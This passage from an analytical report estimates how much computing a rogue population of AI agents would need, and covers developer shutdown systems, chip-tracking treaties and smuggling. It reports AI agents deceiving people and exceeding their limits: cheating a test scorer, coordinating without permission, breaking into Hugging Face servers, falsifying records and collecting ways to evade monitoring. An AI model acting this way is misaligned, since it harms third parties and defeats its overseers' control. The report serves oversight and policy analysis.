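The company's own fleet is then the more useful denominator, because the company decides what its chips run and is best placed to notice anything odd. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 1% of its fleet is 17,000 H100e. That is less than 0.1% of the reference stock, but renting that many would have cost $190 million to $240 million a year at August 2025 prices for long contracts.

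The table gives the same calculation for each of the five leading labs, assuming that a copy of a top model needs 0.5 to 2.5 H100e:

| Lab | 1% of its fleet (H100e) | Copies of a top model on that 1% | METR's 10,000 H100e as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17,000 | 6,800–34,000 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 15,800 | 6,300–32,000 | 0.6% |
| Anthropic | 11,900 | 4,800–24,000 | 0.8% |
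| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 10,000 | 4,000–20,000 | 1.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 6,200 | 2,500–12,000 | 1.6% |

A population at METR's threshold takes up a share of one lab's fleet that is 12 to 32 times as large as its share of the world's stock. That should make it easier to notice, if anyone at the lab is looking. The fleets are growing fast. If OpenAI's grows fourfold in 2026, 1% of it will be almost 70,000 H100e by the end of the year.

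### METR's study of four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether a "rogue deployment" was already possible, meaning a group of AI agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use agents internally.

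According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

When agents faced hard problems, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, mostly to complete the work or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But extra computing power also helps with ordinary tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to use a particular older model but found that the account had run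 out of credit. It searched online for a free model and used that instead.

According to 80,000 Hours, many employees let agents use all their permissions, so an agent could use roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for. The share of a developer's chips that an agent could use to host copies then depends on how much one employee may use. If that were 1,000 H100e (an invented figure), one agent could direct 0.08% of Anthropic's fleet, enough for 400 to 2,000 copies of a top model.

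METR found a far smaller gap at Anthropic. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside the company playing a hostile Claude. He found that an agent might be able to set up enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a leading model. A copy of Kimi K2.6 takes eight H100s, and a copy of the 10-terabyte model that Wijk imagined would take 160. That range is 0.0007% to 0.013% of Anthropic's fleet.

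Rein thought Anthropic would catch such a model within days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything meaningful takes many actions and each one risks discovery. Current models are also poor at this sort of planning. Rein collected 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the company's best internal models could barely tell which ones were.

Poor judgement matters even more outside the company, where a rogue population has to earn its own money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four attempts.

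### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Seven weeks after METR published its conclusions, a much larger group of agents began working together without permission at OpenAI. On 8 July 2026, the company started running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit security flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board by 13 July. About 700 agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

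Most of this activity began when agents got stuck on impossible test tasks and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. The effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

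OpenAI found that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

This wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, though it didn't know what they were doing. OpenAI had already assigned computing power to each agent for its test, and the message board let the agents pool it. Trying to detect a rogue population by checking the fleet for missing chip capacity would therefore have turned up nothing.

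### How much hardware the agents may have used

OpenAI hasn't published how many chips the agents ran on, so their hosting share can only be illustrated with another model. The main model involved was an internal one, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents reasoned at great length. The closest rate from Epoch AI's token estimates is therefore the one for Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token prompts, 0.56 H100e per copy:

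| Group | Copies | H100e | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | 390 | 0.02% |
| Agents on the message board | 1,200 | 670 | 0.04% |
| All agents in the test, if 30,000 ran at once | 30,000 | 17,000 | 1% |

The figure of 30,000 is an assumption, since Wijk and colleagues give only "tens of thousands" and OpenAI launched the agents in several batches. At the rate for a top model of late 2026, the 1,200 agents would have needed 600 to 3,000 H100e, or up to 0.18% of the fleet. If OpenAI's fleet had doubled by July, all these shares would be halved.

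Under any of these assumptions, the agents on the board used well under 1% of OpenAI's chips. Their 670 H100e would be about a fifteenth of METR's threshold. They also had the advantages of a model that OpenAI had never released and free hardware. Renting 670 H100e would have cost $21,000 to $26,000 a day, so the $5,000 that Opus 4.7 failed to increase would have lasted about five hours.

### Stopping copies within 35 seconds

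A developer has much more power over copies on its own machines than over copies scattered around the world. In principle, it can see and stop any job on those machines. It doesn't have to find the chips, persuade a foreign cloud company to act or get a court order.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system the company built to track every job that runs a model in its research infrastructure. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If the system itself fails, model output also stops.

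凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the delay. Jobs must repeatedly get permission to run the model, and Control Room denies it to any job that someone has marked for stopping. The software stores earlier permissions for a short time, so a job can continue until its last one expires. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

In 35 seconds, a copy writing 35 tokens a second would produce only about 1,200 more tokens, perhaps two pages of text. But the agents in July had 11 days between the start of the test and the alert that led OpenAI to them. A copy writing continuously at the same speed would produce 33 million tokens in that time.

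### Noticing and deciding

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team removed their access, and rebuilding the affected service wiped the board. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

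A 35-second stop would have made no difference at any of these points, because nobody gave the order. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's decisive alert.

Once OpenAI investigated in earnest, it linked the agents to Hugging Face within about a day of that alert and began shutting down the tests. This fits METR's conclusion that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. But the agents had been trying to make their records less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Agents that falsified records well could make an investigation much slower.

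Shutting down every copy also took longer than finding the main group. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all jobs using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down. On 29 July, they found and stopped another version from the same family that had been getting little traffic. Control Room should make such a search faster because it tracks jobs centrally, but a job that uses very little hardware is still easy to overlook.

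OpenAI has tried to shorten the time before a decision as well. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests like this one, which ran without it in July. If a severe alert comes in and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already improved them using what it learned from the incident.

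TechSpot reports a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that monitoring AI models could take roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use for inference. Twenty percent of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thought OpenAI used for inference in 2025 would be 96,000 H100e, or between 5% and 6% of the fleet. That is about 140 times as much hardware as the 1,200 agents used in the illustration above.

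### Copies the company can't or won't stop

Control Room covers only part of the hardware that runs OpenAI's models. By November it covered all research on the company's leading models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown procedures. Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, might have to act on the chips where Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

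The stop also does not affect copies whose weights have left the company. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours. In May 2026 it was unclear whether Google had introduced such a rule, and Meta had no known equivalent.

The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the company's planned safeguards. An outside test could check the system's speed fairly easily, but it would be harder to test whether managers would use the system when stopping the copies was expensive.

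That could become the main difficulty as AI does more of a company's work. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the copies doing OpenBrain's research use 6% of its chips. The same share of OpenAI's fleet would be about 100,000 H100e, ten times METR's threshold, all running with the company's approval. If those copies turned against the company, they would need no extra chips, and stopping them would stop most of its research. OpenAI has accepted some disruption of this kind. In late August 2026, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold while it tested its safeguards.

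## Limits on small clusters, and what chip smuggling shows about them

If governments tried to track every AI chip in the world and lost one in 2,000, the missing chips could host a population at METR's threshold.

Two related proposals would track chips in nearly that much detail by requiring monitoring for anyone who holds more than a handful. Both are meant to stop people from training a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every kind of thinking. They deal less with the problem a rogue population poses, which is existing models that keep running.

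### Eight GPUs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They suggest international monitoring begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, roughly eight H100s.

The book's website defends the low number in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. Nobody knows how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous. A limit that is too low hampers a few people's projects, but the authors think one that is too high kills everyone, so they see little point in searching for the exact number. Nine H100s, the smallest set that would break the limit, cost at least $270,000.

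The reference stock of 20 million H100e could be divided into 2.5 million sets of eight, and METR's threshold of 10,000 H100e into 1,250. Each set could run about 30 copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts. A rogue population could therefore reach METR's threshold with 1,250 sites, each within the limit.

Most chips are in large data centres, so inspectors would have to visit fewer than 2.5 million places. The New Carlisle campus alone had the equivalent of 87,500 sets at the end of 2025.

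### MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty with a similar limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would have to register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

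A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. The draft defines the H100e by 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones, but most recent chips have about the same ratio between the two speeds, so the counts are similar.

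Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The number 16 follows partly from the draft's limits on training. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because very few individuals own that many H100s and because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues might lower the threshold to eight if 16 proved too lenient. A draft treaty on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, has the same threshold and caveat.

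Scher and colleagues favor a strict threshold because better algorithms have each year cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third of what it was a year earlier. Sixteen H100s would need 1,000 years to repeat the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. But if algorithms kept improving at that rate for six years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match it, and 16 H100s could finish that run in two years. A December 2025 post from MIRI suggested that the computing needed to catch up with existing models may fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten the six years to about one and a half. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research on such algorithms.

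### The confusion with gaming hardware

A limit of eight GPUs refers to data-centre chips that cost about $30,000 each, not to gaming hardware. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI, so eight H100s have the capacity of 24 to 80 ordinary PCs, and 16 have the capacity of 48 to 160.

The draft could still cover some consumer hardware, though. Scher and colleagues would count any chips that people could configure to train or run AI, including hardware designed for something else. An internet café with more than 50 powerful gaming PCs might therefore be a covered cluster under the draft's wording. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip, among other details, to an annex.

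### Why tracking might work

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from factory to buyer. A United Nations brief on verification (2025) argues that this concentration makes a verification system possible because fewer companies need to cooperate.

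Ownership is concentrated too, with five hyperscalers holding 71% of the reference stock. Their data centres are easy to see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100e from their buildings, power lines and waste heat. A cluster at METR's threshold would therefore be just large enough to spot from above if all its chips were in one place.

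For smaller clusters, governments would need sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians, informers and undercover purchases. The following table shows how long Scher and colleagues expect this to take, and how many clusters of each size a rogue population would need to reach METR's threshold:

| Cluster size (H100e) | When authorities would have registered clusters above this size | Clusters needed for 10,000 H100e |
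|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 100 |
| 16 | Two years | 625 |
| 8 | No date, because the draft exempts them | 1,250 |

Most of the world's chips would be under monitoring within days, because most are in the largest clusters. Small clusters would take much longer. The draft's main text gives countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but its appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. If these clusters held 1% of the reference stock (an invented figure), they would contain 200,000 H100e, 20 times METR's threshold.

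A cluster of 16 H100e draws only 21 to 26 kilowatts, so neither satellites nor grid monitoring would detect it. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records and inspections within a country as only "somewhat useful" at this size.

### Running copies below the limit

People who wanted to break the agreement could try to train a model on many small clusters connected over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of this. MIRI added the memory limit because of these simulations, since some chips have far more memory than an H100 for the same computing power. The original definition would have allowed someone to keep 16 H200s in one place without registering them, and the memory limit lowers that maximum to nine. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and means it needs five times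 as many sites.

MIRI thinks such a network would be very hard to hide, since it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. A rogue population would need far fewer sites if it only ran copies. At nine H200s per site, about 1,100 sites would provide METR's 10,000 H100e. Based on Nvidia's test results, each site could run about a dozen coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

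The limit would hinder a large population more than a small one. A million such agents would need nearly 80,000 sites. They also couldn't use Nvidia's more efficient 72-chip racks outside a monitored facility.

Monitored facilities might not be safe from rogue copies either. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables as one way to enforce the training ban. Slow cables make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference, which is all that rogue copies need. The draft also lets inspectors rerun declared work to check whether it accounts for all the computing used, which could expose undeclared copies. This check would be less useful against agents like those at OpenAI in July 2026, which ran inside a test that the company had started itself.

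Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that checking whether anyone is training a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. They considered this less urgent in 2025 because of what models could do then, but models have become much more capable since.

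### What tracking would miss

Small owners are one of the main gaps. The owners of about 2.4 million H100e in the reference stock are not publicly known. If a register missed 1% of these chips, 24,000 H100e would be unaccounted for, more than twice METR's threshold.

Chips already sold are a larger gap. A government could fairly easily require trackers on new chips, but a requirement that started in January 2026 would have missed the entire reference stock. The untracked share would shrink as companies bought new chips, but the number of untracked chips would fall only as old ones wore out. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not just their share, so they want to find existing chips. Some old chips could run tracking software, but their owners could refuse to install it.

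Renting is a separate gap, because even a perfect register of chip locations wouldn't show who was using each chip. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also puts the rentable part of the reference stock at about 9 million H100e. A rogue AI with money and a plausible identity could rent some of that compute without moving any hardware. ChinaTalk has called for cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks would make renting harder, but an AI might get past them with a stolen identity or a human helper.

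Progress in algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that the threshold would have to fall to a third of its value each year to keep the same control over what people can train. A threshold of 16 H100e would then be below a single H100 after three years and would reach the level of an ordinary consumer PC after about three and a half to four and a half years. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The limits therefore gain time, and how much depends on whether the restrictions on research succeed.

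### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips that reach China anyway provide some evidence of how much hardware can escape a government's notice. Three estimates are available:

| Estimate | Period | H100e smuggled (90% range) | Share of the stock | Multiple of METR's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 1.5% (0.2–9%) | 10 (1–60) |
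| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 2.3% (1–6.5%) | 45 (19–130) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 3.3% (1.5–8%) | 66 (29–160) |

The shares are fractions of the stock at the end of each period, 6.7 million H100e for 2024 and 20 million for 2025. The lowest figure in the table is slightly above METR's threshold.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The table shows Epoch AI's conversion of that estimate to H100e. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, using press reports for the size of orders. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set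 up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips and send some on to China.

As a rough check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers warn that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow from both ends. On the export side, it adds up a dozen alleged cases, totaling about 282,000 H100e, then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of what is smuggled. With both adjustments, the median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

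On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each moved about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result is 700,000 H100e. In its combined estimate, Epoch AI gives more weight to the export side, where court documents provide specific quantities.

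The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detected, and there is little evidence about that share. Before any other correction, the alleged cases would imply a total of about 350,000 H100e if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%.

The three estimates also aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work.

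Public documents reveal only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, that would be about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement.

### What investigators found, and how late

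Two alleged cases account for nearly nine tenths of the H100e in Epoch AI's list. The largest involves Super Micro, an American server maker, whose employees allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, 14 times METR's threshold.

According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, police arrested the company's co-founder and two colleagues on 19 March 2026 for diversions that allegedly took place between 2024 and 2025. The three are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the arrests. But American officials had become suspicious and stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

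The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

A third alleged case, involving a company called Aperia, was about 10,000 H100e, the same as METR's threshold. Investigators can therefore find diversions of this size, and they can find much smaller ones too, as one case on the list involved only six chips. But if an investigation took a year to succeed, a rogue population would have plenty of time to use the hardware or move elsewhere.

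Limited resources may explain some of the delay. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the US agency responsible for export controls had $55 million a year for enforcement.

### How far the comparison goes

The smuggling estimates show that the American government can lose track of large numbers of chips, but not that those chips are hidden from everyone. Selling them isn't illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, and the buyers can run them in ordinary data centres that the Chinese government could find if it wanted to. Under MIRI's agreement, China would have to register these chips itself. Scher and colleagues already assume that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and propose monitoring the black market.

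Smugglers also had companies, staff, warehouses and customers who paid well above the normal price, advantages that a rogue AI might lack. A rogue AI would have to recruit people to do the physical work, and any of them could report it. Governments would probably also search harder for a dangerous AI than they have for smuggled servers.

However, a rogue AI could rent or break into chips that smugglers had already delivered instead of smuggling its own. The owners of those chips would have little reason to contact American investigators. The AI would need only 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate to reach METR's threshold.

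The comparison is therefore most useful for a world without an international agreement, where governments track chips separately and don't share what they know. It suggests that tracking there could miss several percent of the stock. No one yet knows how many chips would escape tracking if the United States and China both wanted to find them.

### Rules on chip location

The main American proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. In early December, Congress was still considering it for the annual defence act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China,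 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies, or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, which Nvidia hasn't confirmed.

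Inspections could be the weakest option. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version provides for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so owners could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal background, but the dummy equipment in the Super Micro case suggests the concern is justified.

The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June sets the same deadline for a final rule, and that rule could include a duty to report failed checks. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027, when the world's stock could be about 120 million H100e.

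Even then, the rule would cover only chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. If it had applied to every chip in the reference stock abroad, it would still have left out the 14.4 million H100e in the United States, 72% of the total.

Such a rule could still make smuggling harder and produce much better data on how many chips go missing. It would do little to stop a rogue AI from renting or hijacking a chip, because the chip would stay where its owner had reported it. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would address renting by giving the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for using controlled chips over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to eeNews Europe. However, its supporters are mainly concerned about Chinese customers, and a rogue AI could pose as an American customer.

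Checking what chips are doing would address the problem more directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms for governing chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready within months. They think engineers could add such mechanisms to existing chips in another one to two years, but only if governments already knew where those chips were.
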